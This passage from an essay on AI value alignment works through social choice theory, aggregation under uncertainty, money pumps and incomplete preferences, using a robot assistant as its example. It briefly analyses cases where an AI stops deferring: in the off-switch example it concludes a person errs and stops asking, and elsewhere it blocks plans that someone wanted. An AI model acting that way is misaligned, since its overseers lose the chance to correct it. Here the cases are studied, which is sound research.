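Arrow's theorem doesn't quite support the first. It shows that no voting rule meets all of its conditions, but not how many reasonable rules remain once we drop one. Several do, and they can pick different winners. In one of Mishra's examples, 30% of people rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and the remaining 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Output 2 wins if we count only first choices. But if we eliminate output 3 and transfer its votes to output 1, output 1 wins by 55% to 45%. The majority preferences form a cycle, so they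 don't settle which result is right. This supports Mishra's recommendation that developers disclose which voting rule they use, since the choice can decide the outcome.

Mishra's second conclusion relies on Sen's theorem, but the example doesn't contain the conflict that the theorem describes. One person ranks three statements about a political party 3, 1, 2, and another ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra gives the second person the final say on two pairs, so the AI should prefer 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The ranking 2, 3, 1 does both and respects the only preference the two people share, which is for 3 over 1. To create the conflict, the second person would have to rank the statements 1, 2, 3, and each person would have to control a different pair. The example would then have the same structure as the case of Petra and Leo.

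Even a correct example wouldn't support Mishra's claim that any AI trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some way. Sen's theorem implies that some combinations of preferences cause a conflict, but many others don't, especially if people care mainly about their own conversations. An AI can also give different answers to different users, as Mishra recommends when arguing for systems that serve narrower groups. This helps with private matters, but the AI still needs a rule for a group's shared decisions. Arrow's theorem applies to any group of two or more whose members might disagree about three options.

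In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), Eckersley thinks Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI. He attributes the impossibility result to two constraints: that nobody can compare different people's preferences, and that people need an incentive to report theirs honestly. Honest reporting isn't one of Arrow's conditions, though it matters for related theorems about voting. Comparing preferences would offer a way to avoid the impossibility, but using an AI doesn't make the comparison easier, because its designers still have to decide what one person's unit of utility is worth in terms of another's.

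Eckersley turns instead to population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that several plausible principles in this field contradict each other. In one of his theorems, we start with a population of very happy people, each with a welfare of 100, and make a series of changes:

1. Raise everyone's welfare to 101 and add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living, with a welfare of 1. Making existing people happier and adding lives worth living shouldn't make things worse.
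2. Give everyone a welfare of 2. If the number of added people was large enough, this more equal outcome should be at least as good.
3. Raise everyone's welfare from 2 to 3, which is clearly better.

The final outcome should therefore be better than the original one. But according to a fourth principle, some very happy population is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. If we start with that happy population, the rankings form a cycle.

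One person can accept all four principles, so the conflict here doesn't come from disagreement. Eckersley concludes that an AI making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a complete ranking of outcomes. It could leave some pairs unranked, but he proves that it must then leave at least two steps of any such cycle undecided, because if it accepted all but one, transitivity would settle the last. It could also assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating each must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/4 or more.

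This makes a good case for uncertainty about ethics, but it doesn't establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that an AI "should not have a utility function". An AI that is unsure which ranking is right can still give each outcome an expected value, as Robbie did when it was unsure how Harriet ranked three hotels. Those values form a complete ranking, which must violate at least one of the principles. Leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked avoids this, but Eckersley accepts that it is then unclear how the AI should act. His suggestions include doing nothing, choosing at random and asking for human supervision.

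Probabilities can also represent disagreement between people. The AI could assign weights of 80% to A over B, 65% to B over C and 55% to C over A, matching the share of the 100 people who hold each preference. *Sophisticated Preference Aggregation* (Sanver and Selçuk, 2007) shows that if the output can be weighted comparisons like these, some rules satisfy unanimity and independence while treating everyone equally. But the AI still has to carry out one policy, and if it always follows the preference with more than half the weight, it faces the majority cycle again.

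## Unanimous preferences under uncertainty

If coherence only means having a complete and transitive ordering, an AI can always satisfy unanimity deference towards consistent people. Once the AI must also maximise expected utility, its ability to do this depends on whether those people agree about the facts.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi studied groups whose members maximise expected utility and give every event the same probability. Suppose Robbie serves such a group, shares its probabilities and maximises the expected value of a utility function U. Suppose also that Robbie prefers one gamble to another whenever everyone in the group does, and that there is at least one pair of gambles on which they all agree. Then U must be a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference to Robbie's choices:

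U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c.

The weights are fixed, none of them needs to be negative, and at least one is positive. The proof has three steps.

1. If everyone is indifferent between gambles p and q, Robbie must be too. Suppose instead that it preferred p. Take two other gambles, r and s, such that everyone prefers r to s. Mix a tiny chance of r into q, and the same tiny chance of s into p. Everyone now prefers the mixture containing q. But if the chance is small enough, Robbie still prefers the mixture containing p, which violates unanimity deference.
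2. Robbie's expected utility for a gamble therefore depends only on the list of people's expected utilities for it.
3. Tossing a coin between two gambles gives each person the average of their two expected utilities, and gives Robbie the average of its own. The same holds for mixtures with other odds. A function that always turns averages into averages like this is a weighted sum plus a constant, and unanimity rules out weights that would make Robbie worse off when everyone gains.

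Deferring to unanimous preferences under uncertainty rules out some ways of valuing equality. Suppose Robbie scores each outcome by the utility of the worst-off person. It would then prefer giving two people a utility of 4 each to tossing a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. But both people prefer the coin toss, because it gives each of them an expected utility of 5. Robbie has to give up either this way of valuing equality or its deference to the pair.

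The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so Robbie could give all the weight to one person and still meet every condition. (Arrow's theorem doesn't apply here, because Harsanyi takes one group's preferences as given and doesn't ask for a rule that covers every group.) *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) rescales people's utilities so that the gap between the best and worst outcomes is the same for everyone. This would have prevented Bob from outvoting 8 billion people, which he could do when the rescaling used variance. But someone who hardly cares which outcome occurs would count as much as someone whose life depends on it.

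### Disagreeing about facts and values

Now suppose people also disagree about the facts. Harriet and Sam live in a remote village, and Robbie is deciding whether to build a bridge to the richer country across the river. The bridge will either modernise the village or bring in tourists who pay to keep it as it is. Harriet wants it to modernise and is 90% confident that it will. Sam wants to preserve it and is 90% confident that the bridge would do that. The story adapts one from Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. Taking no bridge as zero, the values are:

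| | If the village modernises | If the village is preserved | Probability of modernising | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harriet | +1 | −1 | 0.9 | +0.8 |
| Sam | −1 | +1 | 0.1 | +0.8 |
| Robbie (sum) | 0 | 0 | Any | 0 |

If the bridge also makes each of them worse off by 0.1, they still expect to gain 0.7 each, so both want it. But Robbie weights them equally and calculates a total of −0.2 whichever way things turn out. It rejects the bridge whatever probability it gives to modernisation, so no further evidence about the village could change that decision.

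Unequal weights help in this case. If Harriet's utilities count three times as much as Sam's, Robbie will build the bridge whenever it gives modernisation a probability above 0.6. It then sides with Harriet on both the facts and the values. Some other weights would favour Harriet even more.

Suppose Harriet wants to refit her shop for modern customers, which would be worth +1 to her if the village modernises and −8 if it doesn't. She thinks the probability of modernisation is 0.9, so she expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1. The refit would also give Sam a tiny benefit either way, so both want it. Robbie will agree only if it thinks the probability is about 8/9 or more. If it thinks the probability is 0.5, it expects Harriet to lose 3.5.

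By varying the stakes, we can find a project like this that Robbie wrongly rejects unless Robbie's probability is exactly 0.9, the same as Harriet's. Similar projects for Sam require Robbie's probability to be exactly 0.1. Robbie can't hold both probabilities, so to satisfy unanimity deference it must give one person no weight and adopt the other's probability, which makes the other person a dictator. If Robbie must also side with Sam whenever he has a preference and Harriet is indifferent, even a dictatorship fails, because Robbie can no longer ignore Sam.

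Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved general results of this kind in 1979, as did Philippe Mongin in the 1990s. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts these results and adds an impossibility theorem for a broader family of preferences than expected utility, so letting Robbie represent people's beliefs more flexibly may not avoid the problem.

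The conflict arises only if Harriet and Sam disagree about both facts and values. If they differed only about values, Robbie could use Harsanyi's weighted sum. If they wanted the same things but differed about the facts, Robbie could average their probabilities, and any gamble they both preferred would also be better by that average.

Mongin shows that in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, any difference in beliefs, however small, combined with opposite preferences between two outcomes, produces infinitely many cases like the bridge. Suppose Harriet gives modernisation a probability of 0.60 and Sam gives it 0.55. Both now think it more likely than not, so Sam no longer wants the bridge. But both would want to make a bet that Harriet wins if the village modernises and a random number from 1 to 100 is at most 87, and that Sam wins otherwise. Harriet puts her chance of winning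 at 0.60 × 0.87 = 52.2%, while Sam puts it at 0.55 × 0.87 = 47.9%, so each thinks they are more likely to win than lose.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Mongin calls agreement like Harriet and Sam's spurious unanimity, because they share a preference but not the reasons for it. He argues that a preference alone doesn't give an outside observer a reason to act. The observer has to rely on people's reasons, and Harriet's and Sam's conflict. Their agreement therefore doesn't oblige Robbie to build the bridge or to refuse.

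*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives another example, a vote on an amendment. Supporters and opponents each believe they make up more than two-thirds of the voters. Everyone therefore backs a rule requiring a two-thirds majority, expecting to get the result they want. At least one side is wrong about its share of the vote, and both are wrong if the voters are evenly split.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, base a weaker condition on this objection. The AI has to respect unanimity only when people give the same probabilities to the events that matter to the choice. It can then maximise expected utility without making anyone a dictator. Its utility function is a weighted sum of people's utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs.

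With equal weights, Robbie gives modernisation a probability of 0.5 and turns down the bridge, which seems reasonable. But it also turns down Harriet's shop refit, even though she bears nearly all the risk and Sam is happy for her to go ahead. Robbie may be right that she is overconfident, but an AI that blocks her plans because her neighbour has a different forecast isn't deferring to her in any ordinary sense.

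Agreement about probabilities can be misleading too. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white. Harriet and Sam each draw a ball, put it back and privately tell Robbie the probability that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Someone who drew a black ball would say 90%, since the other person probably drew black as well. Someone who drew a white ball would say 10%. If both say 10%, Robbie can infer that both drew white and the number is certainly even, but any weighted average of their answers would be 10%.

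Mongin uses an urn like this to reject even a unanimity principle restricted to people who agree about the facts. The problem disappears if Harriet and Sam hear each other's answers, since each can then work out what the other drew, but an AI that talks to its users separately can't count on that. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection and adds that a planner who knows enough to apply the restricted condition already knows enough to pool people's private information. So Robbie has to work out why people hold their beliefs before averaging them.

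Mongin also applies his argument to cases without uncertainty, where it is less convincing. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the village's traditions and make life more convenient. One group values these effects at +3 and −1, and the other at −1 and +3. Both groups gain 2 overall, so both want the bridge. Mongin thinks their agreement is still spurious. But every weighted sum also favours the bridge, so Robbie can defer without any conflict. Refusing to count this agreement would cast doubt on ordinary compromises, in which each side accepts something it dislikes to get something it wants more.

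In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) say that tastes can't be wrong, but that people who trade because of incompatible beliefs may be making a mistake. Under their condition, a unanimous preference counts if a single probability could justify it for everyone. The uncertain bridge fails this test because the probability of modernisation would have to be above 0.55 for Harriet and below 0.45 for Sam.

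Harriet's shop refit passes the test, since a probability of 0.9 would justify it for both of them. This is better for Harriet, but the impossibility returns because Sam can have similar projects that pass, and Robbie still can't use a probability of 0.9 for her projects and 0.1 for his.

### Letting the AI settle the bet

A contrary proposal lets Harriet and Sam have what they both want. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two people, companies or states deciding whether to build one AI together. They want a Pareto optimal policy, meaning no other policy would be better for one without being worse for the other. Each judges the policies by their own beliefs.

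In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% confident that it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% confident that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this to an equal split, which is worth 20 to each of them.

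A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum can't do this. With equal weights, it values an even split at 20 and giving either person the whole cake at 15, so it always splits the cake evenly. If one person's weight exceeds two-thirds, it always gives that person the whole cake. Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* that at least one person expects less than 27, whatever the fixed weights.

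Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal policy must judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs. It must also adjust the weights as evidence comes in. After the AI has made observations o, person i's weight is proportional to

wᵢ × Pᵢ(o),

where wᵢ is the starting weight and Pᵢ(o) is the probability that the person gave to those observations, given what the AI had done. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake is now worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 to the robot, more than the 20 from sharing it. When people have the same beliefs, their weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

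This approach calculates Harriet's expected utility using her beliefs and Sam's using his, so with equal weights the bridge is worth 0.7 and Robbie builds it. If the village then modernises, Harriet's weight rises to 0.9 and Sam's falls to 0.1. Sam loses both the village he wanted and most of his influence over what Robbie decides next.

Robbie's ranking of plans is still complete and transitive, but it no longer comes from one set of probabilities and one utility function over outcomes. Robbie values the bridge at 0.7 even though it knows that the average of Harriet's and Sam's utilities will be −0.1 whatever happens. Critch shows that Robbie behaves as if a hidden coin had decided both how the world works and whose utilities are correct. This coin, which he calls a fiction, formally makes Robbie an expected-utility maximiser, but only by tying the correct utilities to how the world works.

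Whether this is acceptable depends on why the AI should defer. Dividing the cake by its colour produces a total of 30, compared with 40 for sharing it, so someone concerned with how well Alice and Bob end up would reject the bet. Critch is more concerned with whether people will agree to share an AI at all, because rival nations that can't agree may race to build their own. People's expectations when they sign the agreement matter a great deal to whether they will sign it.

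But the agreement also has to last. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested such an agent in a small simulated grid. One person wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would work as intended. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed moves would fail 20% of the time. When every move did work, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successes. The second person had given those successes a probability of only 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

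In the run where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first person had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero, and no later evidence could have restored it. In both runs, the losing person's expected reward fell sharply once the agent began to favor the other person. Desai and colleagues note that people in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

The proof also assumes that everyone knows one another's beliefs, and Critch lists honest reporting among the problems still to solve. In the cake example, Bob can gain by misreporting his beliefs. Suppose he is still 90% confident that the cake will be green but claims to be only 50% confident. If the cake is red, the weights are now about 0.64 for Alice and 0.36 for Bob, so the robot shares it instead of giving it all to Alice. If it is green, Bob still gets all of it. His expected value rises from 27 to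 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29, while Alice's falls to 0.9 × 20 = 18, less than she would get by always sharing.

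## Whether the AI must be coherent, and what partial rankings allow

Many of the conflicts so far arise only because the AI needs a coherent ordering. A robot that copied the pizza owner's circular preferences would satisfy pairwise deference. The standard objection is that sellers could drain such a robot's budget. That is a good reason to keep cycles out of an AI's preferences, but a much weaker reason to make it rank every pair of options. So the AI could rank only the pairs on which people's preferences are clear and leave the others unranked.

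### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose the robot prefers sausage pizza to plain, plain to pineapple, and pineapple to sausage, just as its owner does. It has a sausage pizza and can spend the owner's money. A seller offers to swap the sausage for pineapple for one cent, and the robot accepts. It then pays the seller another cent to swap pineapple for plain, and a third to swap plain for sausage. The owner now has a sausage pizza again and three cents less. The seller can repeat these trades, using the robot as a money pump, and a thousand rounds would cost the owner $30.

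The swaps leave the owner with the same sausage pizza they started with and three cents less. The owner would rather have kept the three cents, even though the robot could claim that every swap gave them something they preferred.

This simple money pump works only if the robot accepts every trade, doesn't look ahead, and meets someone who offers the trades. The robot could avoid losing money by refusing to pay for any swap. But if the owner would pay a cent to have pineapple instead of sausage, a robot that won't pay it isn't deferring to the owner's preferences about pizza and money together.

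Looking ahead helps more. Suppose the robot knows all three offers in advance, and only the last one costs a cent. It can work backwards from the last offer, where it would pay to swap plain for sausage. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with sausage and a cent less, and it would rather keep its pineapple. So it accepts the first offer, declines the second and pays nothing.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a different series of offers that defeats this strategy. The robot again starts with sausage, and accepting any offer ends the dealings:

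1. It can pay a cent to keep the sausage pizza.
2. If it declines, it can swap sausage for plain, free of charge.
3. If it declines again, it can swap sausage for pineapple, also free.

At the third offer, the robot would take the pineapple. The second offer is therefore a choice between plain and pineapple, and the robot would take the plain. That makes the first offer a choice between plain and a sausage pizza that costs a cent. If the robot would give up more than a cent to have sausage instead of plain, it pays, although it could have kept the sausage for nothing by declining all three offers. The robot pays here because it looks ahead. In a longer version, it pays more than $1 million, provided that small changes in money never alter its preferences among the pizzas.

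The robot could instead plan to decline every offer and stick to the plan. Gustafsson objects that this means keeping the sausage at the third offer while preferring the pineapple. He also considers agents who cannot deviate from a plan once they have made it, but finds it implausible that planning has this effect. That objection is weaker for a machine, because a programmer can build in the restriction. But a robot that keeps the sausage when its owner would rather have the pineapple is no longer deferring to its owner on that choice. The self-torturer's assistant had the same problem when it refused to turn up the dial.

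It's also possible that nobody ever makes these offers. Gustafsson thinks this doesn't matter, because whether someone's preferences are rational shouldn't depend on whom they meet, and he doesn't claim that cycles usually have bad effects. A designer does care about the effects. A person would probably notice the trick after a round or two, but an AI that makes thousands of small purchases might not, and anyone who discovered the cycle would have a reason to exploit it. So exploitation is a real danger for an AI that trades on its own, though only a slight one for an AI that just serves pizza.

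### The dispute over coherence theorems

People who work on AI safety have often drawn a stronger conclusion from arguments like these, that "coherence theorems" show an agent must maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in no way. An example is paying to keep a pizza that was free. They conclude that advanced AI systems will all maximise expected utility if they avoid dominated strategies.

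Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems people cite and found that none shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects axioms to expected utility but doesn't concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that someone can accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain people's probabilities, not their preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It identifies the undominated policies with those that maximise expected utility under some set of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

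A critic replied with a small theorem. Let P(x, y) be what an agent would pay to move from x to y. Suppose its payments never add up to more than zero over a round trip. Then if P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both positive, P(z, x) must be negative, since otherwise the trip from x to y to z and back to x would be a money pump. The pizza robot violates that assumption because it pays 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 cents over its round trip.

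Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which isn't enough to make an agent an expected-utility maximiser. The theorem also assumes, as the critic had said, that the agent puts a price on every swap. By the end, Thornley and the critic largely agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious error or had only left an assumption unstated. That assumption is completeness, and it matters here whoever is right about the history, because an AI that defers to inconsistent people has a reason to give it up.

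### Why gaps are harder to exploit

Harriet is choosing between a hotel by the sea and one near her sister, and she prefers neither. If she were indifferent, taking £1 off the price of the seaside hotel would make her prefer it. If she still prefers neither after the discount, she has a preferential gap, which means that neither hotel is better for her but they aren't equally good either.

Suppose Robbie the robot has the same gap and has already booked the seaside hotel for Harriet. A seller offers to swap it for the one near her sister, and then offers to swap back for £1. Robbie doesn't prefer to refuse either trade, so it may accept both, and Harriet would pay £1 for the room she started with. But Robbie could also refuse, whereas the pizza robot's preferences required it to pay. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the seller may end up only swapping one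 room for another.

He therefore designs a pump that he thinks does force an agent with gaps to pay. Robbie starts with the seaside room, and accepting an offer ends the dealings:

1. Robbie can pay £1 to keep the seaside room.
2. If it declines, it can pay £2 to keep the room.
3. If it declines again, it can swap to the hotel near her sister for free.
4. If it declines that too, it can either keep the seaside room for free or pay £1 to swap.

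At the fourth offer, Robbie could choose either. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent shouldn't continue if it might end up with something worse than what it can have now and can't end up with anything better. By this rule, Robbie takes the free swap at the third offer, because continuing might mean paying £1 for the same hotel. At the second offer, it could then either pay £2 or continue. So it pays £1 at the first offer, to avoid the risk of paying £2.

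Thornley blocks this with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. At the fourth offer, Robbie has already turned down a free swap to the hotel near Harriet's sister, so it won't pay £1 for the same hotel. It also won't pay £2 to keep the seaside room after declining to pay £1. Robbie knows that if it keeps declining, Harriet will get one of the two hotels at no extra cost, so it has no reason to pay.

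The policy also never requires an agent to act against its preferences, if those preferences are transitive and it knows the offers in advance. Suppose the agent turns down A for a choice between B and C. It would do so only if at least one of them wasn't worse than A. If B is worse than A, the policy requires the agent to choose C, which would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and the agent wouldn't have turned down A.

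The pizza robot can't use this policy as easily. In Gustafsson's first series of offers, it would turn down plain before it could choose pineapple, which it considers worse than plain. The policy would then make it keep the sausage, although it prefers pineapple.

Gustafsson thinks it odd for past options to matter. Once the free swap is gone, Robbie has no preference between the two remaining choices, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in paying £1. But even if he is right about what rationality requires, it still allows Robbie to keep the seaside room, and a designer can make sure Robbie does. So the designer has a good reason to avoid cycles and little reason to insist on completeness. As Thornley notes, Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms of expected utility also depend on completeness, although his argument against cycles does not.

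### Ranking only what is uncontested

An AI that is allowed to leave some pairs of options unranked can follow the rule of ranking x above y only when the human's preference for x is uncontested. This rule gives up pairwise deference, because the human may have a preference that the AI lacks, but the AI needn't side with one of the human's preferences against another. Different definitions of "uncontested" give different results.

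Under one definition, from *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009), x ranks above y when the person never chooses y if x is available, whatever else is on the menu and however the options are presented. In the disease problem, a person who chooses the sure programme under one wording and the risky one under the other leaves the two unranked. The result is more useful in the decoy experiment, because some options are still ranked. Someone who chooses the cash over the Cross pen, but switches to the Cross pen when the inferior pen is added, leaves the cash and the Cross pen unranked. Both still rank above the inferior pen, which the person never chooses.

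This ranking can't contain a cycle if the person could face any menu and always chooses something. If it did, the person could face a menu of just the options in the cycle. Each option would rank below another on the menu, so the person couldn't choose any of them.

For the pizza owner, the result depends on what happens when all three pizzas are available. Suppose the robot offers two, and then offers the third against the winner. If it starts with sausage and plain, sausage wins and then loses to pineapple. Sausage is the final winner under one of the other two orders, and plain under the other. Each policy could also win under some order when the 100 people voted. If we treat the order as a frame and rank options only where all frames agree, we can't rank the pizzas or the policies.

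Now suppose the owner always takes plain from the full menu. Plain then ranks above pineapple, and pineapple above sausage, but sausage and plain are unranked. If the robot filled in the missing comparison by transitivity, it would put plain above sausage, even though the owner wants sausage when only those two are left. Bernheim and Rangel describe their criterion as "not universally discerning".

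Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, addresses intransitive choices more directly, treating them as the result of mistakes and trying to recover the preferences behind them. The transitive core ranks x at least as high as y when x does at least as well as y against every option z:

- if y is at least as good as z, so is x; and
- if z is at least as good as x, it is also at least as good as y.

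Sausage fails this test against plain. Pineapple is better than sausage, so pineapple would have to be at least as good as plain, and it isn't. The other two comparisons fail by symmetry, so the core doesn't rank the three pizzas against one another. But if we add the burnt pizza, all three rank above it. That matches Russell's advice to satisfy the consistent part of the owner's preferences.

The core can also add comparisons. In the earlier example of hotels at £100, £104 and £108, Harriet ignored differences of less than £5. She was indifferent between the first two, but only the £100 hotel beats the £108 one. The £100 hotel therefore does at least as well as the £104 hotel against every option and better against one, so the core ranks it first. The £104 hotel ranks above the £108 hotel for a similar reason. This gives the full ranking by price that seemed best for her, even though her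 own indifference was intransitive.

Nishimura also applies the method to majority preferences. The majority cycle among the 100 people has the same form as the pizza cycle, so the core again ranks nothing. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, develop a related idea for gambles. They look for the largest transitive part of a person's preferences that also satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which says that mixing the same third gamble into two others shouldn't change which is better.

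An AI could also keep the discarded preferences. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) describes a person with two relations. One covers easy comparisons and is transitive but possibly incomplete. The other covers choices between two options and is complete but possibly intransitive. The easy comparisons must agree with the choices and combine with them transitively. If sausage over plain were an easy comparison, the owner's choice of plain over pineapple would imply choosing sausage over pineapple. The owner chooses pineapple over sausage, so sausage over plain can't be an easy comparison, and the same reasoning rules out the other two pairs. This structure would at least let a robot record that the owner picks sausage over plain without treating that choice as a reason to rank sausage above plain on every menu.

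Under the remaining definition, the AI ranks x above y only when everyone does. With a single pizza owner, this keeps the whole cycle, because there is nobody to disagree. With the 100 people, it again gives no ranking, because there is no pair they all agree on.

### A set of utility functions

A single utility function can't represent a gap, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. A set of functions can. Let U be the set, and let the AI rank x above y exactly when

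u(x) > u(y) for every function u in U.

For the 100 people, U could contain one function for each of the three rankings they hold. If first place scores 3, second 2 and third 1, policy A scores (3, 1, 2), B scores (2, 3, 1) and C scores (1, 2, 3). No policy scores higher than another on all three functions, so the AI leaves every pair unranked.

Harriet's earlier preferences among four hotels give a more informative set of functions. They allow three rankings, ABCD, ACBD and CABD, and a set with one function for each ranking represents exactly the preferences she told Robbie and those that follow from them. But no set of functions can represent the pizza cycle, because no single function can.

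The same idea works for gambles. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that if we drop completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and assume a suitably strong form of continuity, a set of utility functions represents the preferences. One gamble is at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

A gap is different from uncertainty about a hidden value. Suppose that, across the functions in U, the seaside hotel is worth between £20 less and £30 more to Harriet than the one near her sister. In the off-switch game, Robbie would treat this as a range of possible values for one unknown number. If all the values were equally likely, their average would be +£5, and Robbie would rank the seaside hotel first. If Harriet has a gap, there is no hidden number to estimate by averaging. Robbie would rank the seaside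 hotel first only if its price fell by more than £20, and would rank the other hotel first only if the seaside hotel's price rose by more than £30.

The difference also shows why a gap in a ranking is not the same as a tie. A coherent robot can handle the pizza cycle by treating all three pizzas as equal, but then a one-cent discount on pineapple is enough to make it choose pineapple for its owner. If the robot leaves the pizzas unranked instead, the discount doesn't determine the choice.

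### Reasons to build an AI with gaps

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that rationality doesn't require the overall coherence that expected utility theory demands. It suggests representing incomplete preferences with several utilities for each option, or with a range instead of a single number. It also proposes tool-like AI systems with preferences that are "locally coherent" but don't fit one utility function. A travel assistant might rank hotels consistently, for instance, without ranking them against what its user does with the rest of the day. (The paper would ultimately have such systems follow norms suited to their roles instead of anyone's preferences.)

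Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that current AI agents can't even recognise a gap. His main example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying home to care for his mother. The student might know exactly how much good he would do in either case and still prefer neither, even if joining became slightly more useful. An AI that combines its objectives into one weighted score must rank one option higher or the two equal, so it can't represent a choice that is hard in this way.

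Some systems keep the objectives separate and eliminate an option only if another is better on one objective and at least as good on all the rest. Wang objects that this leaves too much undecided. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both survive, because the cake does better on the objective of eating cake. The method also can't distinguish indifference from an inability to rank. A shopper might be indifferent between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges, or might be unable to rank them, and both bundles would survive in either case.

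A set of utility functions could avoid both mistakes if each function represented a reasonable way of weighing all the objectives together. No reasonable weighting favours the cake. If every weighting gave the two bundles of fruit the same value, they would be tied, and if the weightings disagreed, there would be a gap. Wang explores an ensemble along these lines. Deciding which weightings are reasonable is difficult, because adding more creates more gaps and removing some makes decisions for the user.

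Philosophers also disagree about whether gaps exist. Wang reports that most who work on the subject think they do. A minority think that in a hard choice, either one option is better or the two are equal, and we just don't know which. If the minority is right, Robbie should go back to averaging.

The data that AI systems learn from gives a more practical reason to allow gaps in a ranking. People who compare outputs for a reward model usually have to pick one, even if they can't rank them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that people forced to choose between outputs they can't rank will look irrational to the AI. They may choose the other output when the same pair comes up again, and the AI treats the reversal as an error.

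In the off-switch game, that would give Robbie less reason to defer. Waiting for Harriet's decision was worth 18 − 26e if she made mistakes with probability e, and booking at once was worth 10. If she tosses a coin because she can't compare booking with not booking, Robbie may conclude that e = 0.5. Waiting then seems worth only 5, so Robbie stops asking. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the AI must stop assuming that people's preferences are complete.

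Forcing someone to choose can also create cycles. If Harriet can't compare any two of three options and tosses a coin for each pair, she has a 25% chance of producing a cycle, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Leaving those options unranked would describe her correctly, but it would be less accurate for the pizza owner, who has three definite preferences and would give the same answers tomorrow.

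### Choosing within the gaps

A partial ranking gives an AI the least guidance where people disagree most. If the ranking requires everyone to agree, one dissenter among 8 billion people is enough to leave a pair of options unranked, yet the AI still has to act. Wang describes how researchers simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donor livers, identified the best trade-offs between objectives such as fewer deaths and fairer access across regions, and left policymakers to choose among them. That works when there is time to deliberate, but a self-driving car has to choose a path at every moment and can't consult anyone about each choice.

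Wang thinks that even with more time, an AI would have trouble resolving a hard choice instead of just picking an option. People can deliberate and form a preference without learning any new facts. An AI could do the equivalent by changing its own objectives, but if it did this on a user's behalf, it would be deciding the question instead of deferring.

The AI therefore needs another rule for options that the partial ranking doesn't compare, and that rule may determine most of its decisions. If the rule is to keep the current policy unless everyone prefers a change, and the 100 people start with policy B, they keep it even though 80 of them prefer A. If the AI instead goes through the options in a fixed order, such as C, B, A, and takes the first one that has no other option ranked above it, it behaves on these three policies exactly like an AI with a complete ranking chosen by its designer.

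The most deferential rule is to ask the person about each pair as it comes up. For the pizza owner, this brings back the cycle, so the seller can offer the three one-cent swaps again. Gaps can also lose money without a cycle. If Harriet's seaside hotel might be worth £20 less or £30 more to her than the other hotel, a robot that accepts any trade within the gap could pay £20 to leave it and £30 to return. This would cost her £50, and the seller could repeat it.

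Thornley's policy stops both. Suppose the pizza robot has no preferences of its own among the toppings, prefers paying less for the same pizza, and otherwise does what the owner says on each swap. It pays a cent to swap sausage for pineapple, and another to swap pineapple for plain. It then refuses to pay a third cent to swap back to sausage, because a sausage pizza with three cents less is worse than the one it gave up. The owner ends up with a plain pizza and has spent two cents. The robot has still refused a swap that the owner wanted, but only the one that would have returned the owner to sausage with less money.

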